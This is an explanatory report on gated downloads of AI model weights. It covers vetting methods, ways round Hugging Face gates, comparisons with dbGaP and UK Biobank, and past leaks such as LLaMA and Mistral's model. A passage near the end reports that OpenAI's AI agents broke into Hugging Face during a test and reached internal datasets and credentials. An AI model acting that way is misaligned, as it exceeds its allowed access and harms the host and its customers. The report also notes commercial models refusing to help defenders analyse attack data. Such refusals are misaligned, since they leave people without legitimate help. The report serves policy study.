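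A host's download records would miss many of these applications. Instructions for about 43% of them mentioned one alternative distributor, while instructions for 14% mentioned downloading directly from the host that 10a Labs had searched for models. The number of new applications began to rise months before the surge in altered models, so a regulator who watched only uploads and downloads on the main host would have noticed the trend late.

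Even good public signals may not stay useful. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, lists the signals that hosts publish, including download counts, example images and the base model that the uploader claims to have used. Uploaders supply many of these and can easily falsify them. The signals also disappear when people move their models to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels. The paper treats it as an unsolved question which signals predict malicious use.

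### Searching millions of downloads for a few criminals

Suppose researchers did find a useful signal. In an invented example, 3 million people each download a model once, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. The host builds an automatic flag that catches 90% of those 100 people and wrongly marks only 1% of the others.

The flag marks 90 of the 100 malicious downloaders and misses ten. It also marks 29,999 innocent people, which is 1% of the remaining 2,999,900. Only 90 of the 30,089 alerts are correct, or about one in 334. If each alert took an hour to investigate, checking them all would take about 15 full-time investigators a year.

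Malicious downloaders are so rare that catching all 100 of them instead of 90 would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the host could flag no more than about one innocent person in 33,000. That seems far beyond what a host could achieve from a time, a rough location and the name of a program, since a security researcher and a criminal can download the same model with the same software on the same afternoon.

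The same flag would be much more useful if applied to a smaller group or to someone already under suspicion. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Who is checked | Share who are malicious | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 million downloaders | 1 in 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 300 approved applicants, one of them malicious | 1 in 300 | 23% |
| Suspects whom other evidence makes 20% likely to be malicious | 1 in 5 | 96% |

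Among the 300 approved applicants, the flag would produce about four alerts, one of them probably correct. If the developer had checked applicants' identities before approving them, it could call all four people and ask about their work. With 3 million anonymous downloaders, the host often wouldn't know whom to contact even if an alert was correct.

The 96% figure for suspects holds only if the flag is independent of the evidence that made them suspects. If police suspected someone because of an unusual download pattern, and the same pattern triggered the flag, the flag would add no new information. Independent evidence might be a payment, a victim's report, or a malicious application published under the suspect's name.

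Evidence of misuse might also come from a seized computer. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* gives the example of an abusive image that contains a watermark, a hidden signal showing which model produced it. The watermark can help investigators work out whether the computer's owner made the image or only downloaded it. If the model host's records show that the owner's account downloaded that model a week before the image's date, they would strengthen the case that the owner made the image, even if the owner has since deleted the weights.

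## How does a gated download work, and how can a downloader be vetted?

On Hugging Face, a model's author can turn on gated downloads for any repository. How much an approval means depends on the author's checks beforehand, which can range from none to a contract co-signed by the applicant's university.

### Getting through a gate

Users request access to a gated model on its page. If the author has kept automatic approval, they get the files immediately. If the author has switched to manual approval, the request waits until the author accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face emails the author about new requests as they arrive or once a day. When the model belongs to an organisation, the emails go by default to the organisation's first five administrators.

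After approval, the account's access token also works for the gated model, so anyone else who gets the token can download the model too.

If the author rejects a request, the account that made it cannot apply again. The applicant sees a rejection message, and the author can add a reason of up to 200 characters. The author can also reject someone who already has access, or cancel the approval, which resets the request to pending. Either action blocks the account from further downloads of the model, including later versions, but does not affect files the person has already downloaded. If the author checks only email addresses, a rejected applicant can apply again from a second account.

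Developers with many applicants can automate these decisions through Hugging Face's API. The developer's program fetches the pending requests, runs the developer's chosen checks, and sends back a decision for each username. It can also approve an account that never applied on Hugging Face, so the developer can take applications on its own website, as Meta did for Llama 2. Hugging Face mentions developers who sell access this way, using a script to approve a customer's account after the customer pays elsewhere. A developer could connect an identity-checking company the same way. Developers on the Enterprise plan can also group several models and datasets and approve an applicant for all of them at once.

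Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to whole organisations. If ten engineers at a company need a gated model, each can apply, but it is easier for one to apply and copy the files to a shared server. The developer's list then shows only one of the ten users. If that person leaves the company, their account keeps its access until the developer finds out and revokes it.

The developer of a gated model can block users in the European Union, for example because the licence forbids distribution there. Hugging Face determines who is in the EU from the user's IP address, so the block stops a Canadian on holiday in Rome but not an Italian who lives in Toronto. Somebody in Rome can get around it by using a VPN server in Switzerland.

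Automatic approval registers people without vetting them. Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model*, an empty repository that demonstrates the feature, tells applicants that they must hold a valid certificate from CITI, a provider of research ethics courses. The form asks for a link to the certificate in an ordinary text box. Under automatic approval, nobody opens the link before the applicant gets the files, so any link would work. The developer could review the answers later and remove accounts with bad links, but their owners could already have downloaded the files.

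### Six kinds of check

A developer that chooses manual approval or writes its own script has to decide what to check. The table lists six options, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | What it establishes | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email | The applicant can read messages sent to the address | Almost nothing | The applicant's identity |
| Institutional affiliation | An institution has given the applicant an address or a post | Seconds to minutes; excludes independent researchers | Former members and stolen accounts |
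| Identity document | The applicant's face and name match a government document | A few minutes, a vendor's fee and a store of sensitive data | What the applicant intends |
| Sanctions screening | The name is not on a government list | Seconds, plus time to clear false matches | Everyone who is not on a list |
| Training certificate | The applicant has completed a course | Hours of the applicant's time | Whether they will follow the rules |
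| Agreement backed by an institution | An employer accepts responsibility for the applicant | Weeks or months | An insider who breaks the agreement |

Software can check affiliation by sending a link to the applicant's work address and comparing the part after the @ sign with a list of known institutions. This takes little effort, but a large university may have tens of thousands of such addresses, most of them belonging to students. The check also excludes people without an institution. Clubic raises this problem about proposals to make open platforms examine developers' profiles before giving them access to certain functions, saying it would be harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part.

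Checking an identity document takes longer but is now routine. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check the company uses for some features of its closed models. The user holds a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card up to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, phone-based licences or student cards. The check usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona, holds the images.

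A check like this for gated downloads would make it harder for rejected applicants to reapply under another identity, since a second passport is much harder to get than a second email account. It would also make download records far more useful to investigators. But a person with a genuine passport and no criminal record can still intend harm, or can apply on behalf of someone who would fail the check.

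Sanctions screening compares an applicant's details with government lists of people and organisations that others may not do business with. It is only worth doing once the developer has confirmed the applicant's name, because someone on a list could otherwise apply under a false one. Common names also cause false matches. If 1% of 10,000 honest applicants share a name with someone on a list, a person has to clear 100 cases. Screening would also miss most potential misusers, such as a man who wants to make abusive images of a neighbour, because they are not on any list.

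A training certificate is better suited to preventing accidents, because it shows that the applicant has at least seen the rules on, say, handling medical data. Before relying on it, the developer has to confirm with the training provider that the certificate is genuine and belongs to the applicant. The text box in Hugging Face's example does not check this.

### When Anthropic could not check nationality

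An applicant's nationality is harder to establish than it looks, as Anthropic found in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released three days earlier. The Commerce Department required a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

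The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The information that an online service normally has about its customers is weak evidence of citizenship. A French engineer living in Boston, for example, connects from an American address and pays with an American bank card. Even an identity document may not prove citizenship. Anthropic's identity check accepts driving licences, which American states issue to foreign residents as well as citizens. A developer that needs to know nationality has to require a passport or equivalent, which many Americans do not have.

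Knowing every account holder's nationality would still not have been enough to identify every foreign user. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their internal tools through the API. A foreign employee can then use the model through the employer's software without logging in to Anthropic. Gated downloads have the same problem when an approved engineer puts the weights on a shared server.

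On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Access returned because the company no longer had to exclude foreigners, so the episode doesn't show that anyone found a way to tell foreign users from domestic ones.

Both models were closed, so the case is only a limited guide to downloads. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no time to verify their identities. A developer that gates a download can make each applicant wait until someone has checked their passport, which is feasible for a few hundred applicants. But Anthropic could switch both models off within hours of a new order, which no developer can do with weights that people have already downloaded.

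### Strict vetting at dbGaP

Medical researchers have used a much stricter kind of gated download for almost two decades. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data about study participants. Scientists can download data about individual participants only after their employer and an NIH committee have approved a particular project.

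NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires an applicant to be a permanent employee at a level equivalent to a professor or senior researcher, and to directly oversee the staff who will use the data. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply, so they can work with the data only under someone who is eligible.

The applicant describes the planned research and names the colleagues who will take part and an IT director who can take responsibility for the security of the institution's computers. The application then goes to the institution's signing official, who is registered with NIH and can make commitments on the institution's behalf. If the official co-signs, a data access committee compares the planned research with the uses that the study's participants agreed to. The committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for changes. Approval lasts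 one year, after which the researcher must renew or close the project.

Under the agreement they sign with NIH, the researcher and the institution may not share the data with anyone who isn't named in the application. Collaborators at another university have to apply through their own institution, and a researcher who changes jobs has to close the project and apply again through the new institution. If data leaks, the institution must notify NIH within 24 hours of discovering the leak and send a detailed written report within three business days. NIH also publishes each researcher's name, institution and approved project, whereas Hugging Face shows its list of approved accounts only to the model's author.

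The co-signature gives NIH leverage that a model developer does not have over a lone applicant. If an institution breaks the terms, NIH can suspend its access to all the controlled genetic datasets that the policy covers. The university therefore has a reason to supervise each laboratory, since one laboratory's carelessness can make the others lose access too. A company with a single gated model could threaten to withhold that model and perhaps future ones, but this might matter little to a large university.

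The review committees work mainly from documents, so a dishonest professor with a plausible project and a cooperative signing official would probably be approved. According to NIH, the most common reasons for rejection are an inadequate letter from an ethics board, a research plan that does not match the permitted uses, and personnel errors, such as applicants naming themselves as the signing official. Committees do ask about possible harm to groups of people, and NIH can refuse a project that might endanger national security. Once the data are on the university's computers, NIH depends largely on the researcher and the institution to report what happens to them.

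This process can take months. NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive*, help pages from the NIH centre that runs the database, gave the average committee review as two weeks in 2017. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, which describes the experience of researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports two to three months for a straightforward application to a controlled database and up to six months for a complicated one. Much of the difference comes from steps outside the committee, including the university's own legal review.

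A delay that long would rule out some valuable uses of a model. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. If approval took two months, a victim that had not planned ahead would get the weights long after the attack was over.

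### Applying the procedure to biological models

Some biological AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences and can help people design new molecules. They are probably the easiest models to fit into a procedure like dbGaP's, because many of the scientists who would use them already work at institutions with signing officials, ethics boards and IT directors. *Beyond the Binary* recommends verified-access programmes for risky but scientifically useful models. These programmes would have to define who counts as a credentialed researcher, and they could copy dbGaP's requirement of a senior post at an institution that co-signs the request almost unchanged.

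The committee's job would be harder to copy for biological models. A dbGaP committee has a fairly clear standard, since each dataset comes with the limits that its participants agreed to. Without such limits to apply, reviewers would have to judge whether a project could help someone make a dangerous organism. That requires specialists, who might well disagree.

The agreement would also need a rule about derivatives. NIH's version covers both a controlled dataset and the data that researchers derive from it. For a biological model, an equivalent clause would forbid an approved laboratory from posting a fine-tuned version on an open page, as laboratories routinely do with their other models.

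A model leak would also matter more than a leak of genetic data, because whoever obtains the model gets all of its capabilities. A stolen genetic dataset harms the privacy of the people in it, and NIH can limit how many people one leak exposes by approving access to each dataset separately.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of applicants largely determines which checks are practical for a developer. The table below assumes three hypothetical levels of effort per applicant: five minutes to glance at a form, 30 minutes to confirm the applicant's identity and employer and read their research plan, and five hours for five committee members to spend an hour each. It also assumes that a full-time reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

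| Applicants | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | 5,000 hours (2.5 reviewers for a year) | 50,000 hours (25 reviewers) |
| 1 million | 83,333 hours (42 reviewers) | 500,000 hours (250 reviewers) | 5 million hours (2,500 reviewers) |

With 100 applicants, a developer can afford even a committee review. With 10,000, a small team can handle the 30-minute check if the applications arrive evenly over the year. They probably won't, since people want a new model when it comes out. Clearing 10,000 applications within a week would take 125 reviewers working 40 hours each. With a million applicants, the 30-minute check would cost $20 million at $40 an hour, which a large developer could afford but a university laboratory could not.

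Data access committees sometimes use more labour than the 30-minute check assumes. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 37% of committees require the full committee to process each request, which often means that more than five members review it separately. Only 11% let a single member do it. Most of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month, and 71% of members said the work was not explicitly part of their job description. The paper argues that human review alone is unlikely to keep up with rising demand without much higher costs.

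dbGaP seems at first to be a counterexample. ASHG (2023), the American Society of Human Genetics, reports more than 400,000 approved requests in five years, or about 80,000 a year. But these are requests for data, and one application can include requests for many datasets. In early figures from NIH, 3,597 researchers accounted for 30,374 requests, more than eight each.

A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) also suggests that the number of separate applications is much smaller than the 80,000 requests. It estimates that people spend a total of 9,784 hours a year filling in dbGaP's forms, not counting the reviewers' time. That would be about seven minutes per request, far too little to write a research plan. Either the estimate is too low, or most requests add datasets to an application that the researcher was already making. dbGaP is good evidence that strict vetting can work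 for thousands of senior scientists, but this only weakly supports the idea that it could work for a million strangers.

A developer could reduce the work by automating the easy cases. Suppose a million people apply, an automatic identity check passes 95% of them, and a person spends 30 minutes on each of the rest. The total falls from 500,000 hours to 25,000, or about a year's work for 12 full-time reviewers. But people fail identity checks because of blurry photographs and expired documents, so most of the 50,000 applicants sent to reviewers would be honest. A well-prepared applicant with harmful plans would pass the automatic check without human review.

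The developer could instead choose which applications a person reviews based on the model's capabilities and the applicant's intended use. This would focus reviewers' effort where it matters more, but applicants would soon learn which answers led to quick approval.

### If someone breaks into the host

Even perfect vetting fails if someone can get the files without applying. Hugging Face's API lets any program that has a token with write access to the repository approve any account. Someone who stole that token from the developer could approve their own account, and their download would look like any other approved download.

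The host has to be secure as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In its first public account, on 16 July, Hugging Face said the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

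A fuller report, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026), followed later that month. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with the test the agents were trying to pass. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries on datasets. If this account is complete, the agents took no gated weights and did not see the lists of people approved to download them.

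Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the findings cover only what Hugging Face examined. The company saw no bulk extraction from its databases in those systems, but this does not prove that no data was taken. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to confirm what its models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies, suffered two separate break-ins in October 2026. Clubic reports that the attackers in the first viewed billing information and, for some customers, datasets and the weights of unfinished models. The second began on 24 October and gave attackers access to tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. In a statement on 9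 November, Fireworks said the compromised material included model weights and datasets, according to Inc. Russia.

Someone approved to download a gated model may well run it on a rented service like Fireworks. The service then holds a copy of the weights, but the developer's vetting of the applicant did not cover the service's security. To address this gap, dbGaP asks researchers who want to use a cloud company to name it and describe how they will protect the data. A model developer could ask for the same information, but many reviewers would presumably have approved Fireworks, which had more than 10,000 customers before the attacks.

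Vetting also creates records that are worth stealing. The Fireworks attackers obtained the names and driving licence numbers of Uber drivers, which Uber had stored with Fireworks. Inc. Russia reports that almost 150,000 drivers were affected and links the theft to the second break-in. In *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor*, da Costa dates it to the first, reporting that Uber learned of the intrusion on 9 October and that at least 7,870 people in three states were affected. A developer that checked the passports of a million applicants would hold a much larger collection. It could delete the images after each decision and keep only the name and the result, but investigators could then not re-examine a document that turned out to be forged.

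## What happened when weights were released only to approved people?

Some restricted releases leaked within days or months, while others have no known leak after several years. The main AI cases began between 2019 and 2024, and most of the models are weak by current standards. These cases are still useful evidence because people leaked the weights by copying and sharing files, which is no harder now. UK Biobank, a British health database, is a more recent comparison. Its approved researchers repeatedly posted data online by accident, and in April 2026 sellers advertised its data on a Chinese shopping site.

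### GPT-2 and OPT-175B

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

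OpenAI gave a few outside researchers early access to the larger models. It chose these partners itself and had them sign a legal agreement. In August 2019 it named four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Their projects included studies of how easily generated text fools people and how extremists might use the model.

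None of these partners is known to have leaked the model, but other people replicated it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The restriction kept OpenAI's own files private for nine months, but the public had a rough equivalent after six.

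Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was closer to a modern gated download. Meta published the smaller OPT models openly but required people to apply for the largest, which had 175 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It accepted researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, for non-commercial use only. Meta does not appear to have published how many applicants it approved, and there is no well-known leak of the weights.

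Few outsiders could have used a leaked copy. At two bytes per parameter, the weights took up 350 gigabytes, and Meta's software needed 16 data-centre chips to run them. People who wanted a similar model could pay to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. So the lack of a leak may reflect low demand more than good vetting.

### Meta's first LLaMA

Nine months later, Meta applied almost the same rule to a model that many more people wanted. On 24 February 2023, the company announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and hobbyists had nothing comparable they could run themselves. In the announcement, quoted by Vice, Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, to people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and to industry research laboratories. The licence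 allowed only non-commercial research.

Meta emailed approved applicants a link to download LLaMA's files. Like a Hugging Face access token, the link worked for anyone they forwarded it to. On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted on an anonymous message board a way to download LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the post offered the entire package. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the model spread quickly across the internet.

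Unlike OPT-175B, LLaMA was useful to people with ordinary computers. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. The software compressed each parameter from 16 bits to about 4, which cut the file from roughly 14 gigabytes to 4.

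Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests against copies of the model. Meta also sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that people were using to download the leaked files. These requests could not remove copies already on people's computers. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it defended its release strategy and kept giving approved researchers access.

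In June 2023 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak. In their letter, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they called the protections around the release "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to track the model's distribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that it provided. They wanted answers by 15 June, but Meta does not appear to have published the number of approvals.

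The letter is weak evidence that better vetting would have prevented the leak. The senators did not know how Meta had vetted applicants, and nobody seems to have publicly identified the person who posted the files. That person could have been an approved researcher, an applicant who had lied, or someone who got the files from a colleague. Stricter identity checks might have stopped a dishonest applicant, but probably not the other two.

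Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 for research and most commercial uses, and the application form became closer to a registration form. By then the company had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. At 30 minutes each, checking them all would have taken 25 reviewers working full-time for a year. The leak was probably not the only reason for the change, since the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

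### Later Llama models and SAM 3

Meta has kept later Llama models behind a form, but anyone who wants the weights can now get them without filling it in. The licence lets recipients redistribute the files if they include the licence and credit Meta. Other publishers soon offered copies without a form, often compressed or converted for particular software. These copies are usually not leaks, because Meta permits them.

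Some applicants have reported that Meta turned them down without saying why. In a forum thread titled *Hugging Face Gated Community*, one user said they had been rejected for Llama 3.2 3B, a small text model. Another, in the United States, reported an instant rejection for a larger Llama model. Someone had heard that Meta was refusing people in the EU, and a user in Singapore wondered whether there was an embargo there too. The Llama 3.2 licence does exclude EU residents, but only from the versions that process images.

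An instant rejection suggests that software made the decision, perhaps because of the applicant's country or name, or a badly completed form. The posts don't prove that Meta had any particular policy, and people whom Meta approved had little reason to post. But the posts do show that a rejection achieved little, since the first reply recommended another publisher's ungated copies. One user had relied on these copies from the beginning because getting permission was too much trouble. A gate can therefore keep honest users, as well as dishonest ones, out of the developer's records.

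Meta also requires approval to download SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects in images and videos. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asked Meta to reopen a rejected application for robotics research at Harbin Institute of Technology in China. The user mentioned no reason for the rejection, and nobody had replied publicly. Meta may have rejected the application because the US government has restricted exports to the institute since 2020, or because of a typing error on the form.

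Llama's licence has not made up for the weak approval process. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibits.

### A leak from one of Mistral's few customers

In late 2023 the French developer Mistral gave only a few selected customers early access to a language model it had retrained from Llama 2. In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a compressed copy online. People who tried it found it unusually capable and noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own commercial model.

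Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on 31 January that the model was Mistral's. He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said the copy carried a watermark. He also said the model was old and that Mistral had distributed it quite openly, so the company may have guarded it less carefully than its newest work.

A customer in this position has a business relationship to protect, but its employees may not care much about it. Mistral does not appear to have announced any penalty. Mensch responded publicly by suggesting that the uploader might credit the company.

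### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. When the company described the model in *Nature* in May 2024, it offered outsiders only a website with a daily limit on predictions. More than a thousand people signed a letter objecting that scientists could not properly check or build on the work without its code. In November 2024 the company published the code and started giving the weights to academics on request.

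Applicants fill in a form, and Google DeepMind decides at its discretion, aiming to answer within a few working days. Its terms forbid commercial use and sharing the weights outside the recipient's organisation. Only people who received the weights directly from Google may use them. The company does not appear to have published how many applicants it has approved.

No leak seems to have been publicly reported in the two years since. The weights take up only about a gigabyte, so their size would not have prevented one. But the recipients are mostly scientists who publish under their own names, so they would risk their reputations as well as their access by leaking them. Unauthorised users would also find it hard to publish results from a leaked copy.

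Outsiders also have less reason to look for an unauthorized copy of AlphaFold 3's weights. Within weeks of their release, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, a similar model whose weights anyone can download and use commercially. A drug company that cannot get AlphaFold 3 can use Boltz-1 or one of several alternatives without breaking any license terms.

### UK Biobank's vetted researchers

UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, vetted applicants more thoroughly than Meta apparently did for LLaMA. It has published a detailed account by its Oversight Committee of what went wrong (UK Biobank, 2026).

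An institution that wants access to UK Biobank's data must have a record of legitimate health research and be in a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation, and software screens researchers and institutions against sanctions lists. The institution then signs a contract that forbids sharing the data and requires it to delete its copy when the project ends, normally after three years. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download data on these terms. It had removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers from the data.

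The first problem was carelessness. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the computer code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded UK Biobank participants' data along with the code. UK Biobank's chief executive said that the charity first found such a case in 2022 and had the data removed immediately (Collins, 2026). The charity kept finding more cases. By March 2026, data had appeared online dozens of times, according to a Guardian investigation described in Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people.

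BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that the charity had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. Collins emphasised that the files contained no names and that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The researchers who posted the files had passed the vetting honestly and meant no harm, and background checks are not designed to identify people who will later upload data by mistake.

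UK Biobank has since added checks aimed at this mistake. It trains researchers in data security and searches code-sharing sites every day. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to register their accounts on those sites and run a checking tool before they post code on GitHub. A model developer could ask the same of approved laboratories, and a known weight file would be easier to search for than fragments of a health database.

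### Data for sale in April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar projects. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to sell data about individual participants. Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

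UK Biobank traced the data by comparing samples and screenshots from the sellers with its records of what each project had received. The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The remaining listing is still unexplained, because its screenshot matched one hospital's project while the dataset matched another's. The Oversight Committee warns that it could verify little of what the institutions told it.

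If the two hospitals' accounts are correct, people who had never been vetted took the data by using the access of vetted colleagues.

The exports also happened after UK Biobank had largely stopped downloads. In 2024 it had moved most work to its Research Analysis Platform, where scientists analyse the data on cloud computers that UK Biobank rents. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still export their results. Nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported them this way.

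Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that none of the data were sold. But a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained what appeared to be real participant data through one of the listings. The charity's existing tools for finding exposed data had not flagged them. UK Biobank banned the hospitals it considered responsible, and Britain's data-protection regulator started looking into whether anyone outside the charity had committed a crime.

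### From downloads to a supervised platform

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April at the government's request. The charity decided not to reopen the platform until it could check what researchers take out. Checking by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, so the charity is buying an automated system, which it expects to have in 2027.

Downloads made before the 2024 change are harder to deal with. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data then, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it was already too late to audit data that had leaked online.

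Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that UK Biobank would restore access only to institutions that had completed their training and reports and deleted data from finished projects. As with dbGaP, the threat of losing access gives universities a strong reason to comply, although confirming deletion doesn't prove that they deleted the data.

Collins planned to start reopening in September, but researchers were still asking for news mid-month. According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin, he announced on 22 October that an independent security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control health data. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists new rules, including two-factor authentication and automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity. University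 of Manchester Research IT's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invites researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening on 16 December, but does not say that access has resumed.

The AI equivalent would be to let approved researchers experiment with a model on the developer's computers, as the senators suggested to Meta. The developer would keep the weights, but researchers would have less freedom. When UK Biobank moved to its platform, scientists who work with medical images objected that it lacked the tools they needed, and the charity had to let some of them continue downloading data. A shared platform can also fail for everyone at once, as happened when thousands of honest scientists lost access for months because of what a few people did.

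### Why did some releases leak and not others?

| Case | Approved recipients | Value to outsiders | Known penalty for a leak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before full release | Four named partners | High interest, but others could train a similar model | None needed | No known leak; a replica after six months |
| OPT-175B | Not public | Low, since few could run it | None needed | No known leak |
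| LLaMA | Not public; over 100,000 requests | High; the smallest version ran on a laptop | None announced | Leaked in a week |
| Mistral's early-access model | A few customers | High | None announced | A customer's employee leaked it |
| AlphaFold 3 | Not public | High, but free alternatives exist | None needed | No known leak |
| UK Biobank | More than 22,000 researchers | High for scientists | Bans on institutions | Repeated accidental exposure; three sale listings |

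UK Biobank's figures give a rough estimate of how the risk of exposure grows with the number of recipients. If each of the 80 takedown notices involved a different person, about one in 275 of the 22,000 researchers (0.36%) exposed data. If recipients act independently and each has a chance *p* of exposing the files, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one exposure if *p* = 0.36% |
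|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 190 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

The true rate for weights could be much higher or lower. Several notices may have concerned the same researcher, and some exposures may never have led to a notice. A researcher is less likely to upload a 100-gigabyte model by accident than a small table of data, but more people may want to leak a popular model. Even so, a developer that approves a thousand people would need each of them to be far more reliable than UK Biobank's researchers to have a good chance of avoiding a leak.

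Mistral's leak shows that releasing weights to a small group is not always safe. With ten customers, for example, each would need a 6.7% chance of causing a leak for the overall chance to be 50%. Mistral may have been unlucky, or its customers may have been riskier than UK Biobank's researchers. Each customer is also a whole company, and any employee with access to the files can leak them.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between OPT-175B and LLaMA, which Meta offered to the same kinds of people under similar non-commercial terms. Only LLaMA is known to have leaked, which suggests that it leaked mainly because people wanted it more and could run it more easily. But LLaMA probably also had more approved recipients who could leak it. Meta has not published the number of recipients for either model, so we can't separate the effect of demand from that of the number of recipients.

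It is even harder to explain why AlphaFold 3's weights have stayed private. Google DeepMind's vetting may have worked, scientists may have feared for their reputations, or the free alternatives may have removed the motive to leak them. Any of the three would produce the same result. A better test would be a small, powerful model with no good substitute, released to several hundred people whose identities the developer had verified.

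The cases also provide little evidence about whether penalties deter violations. UK Biobank could ban whole institutions, and people there still took data. But the bans fell on the hospitals, and the two people who reportedly took the data, a postgraduate and a temporary worker, had less to lose. Nobody can count the researchers whom the threat of a ban deterred, either.

The absence of a known leak is also limited evidence that weights stayed with approved people. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model became known because someone posted the weights publicly. If an approved researcher had quietly given OPT-175B or AlphaFold 3 to a friend, a company or a government, the developer would probably never have found out. UK Biobank had tools searching for exposed data, but it learned of the Xianyu listings only because a stranger sent an email.

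## Why does monitoring end once someone has the weights?

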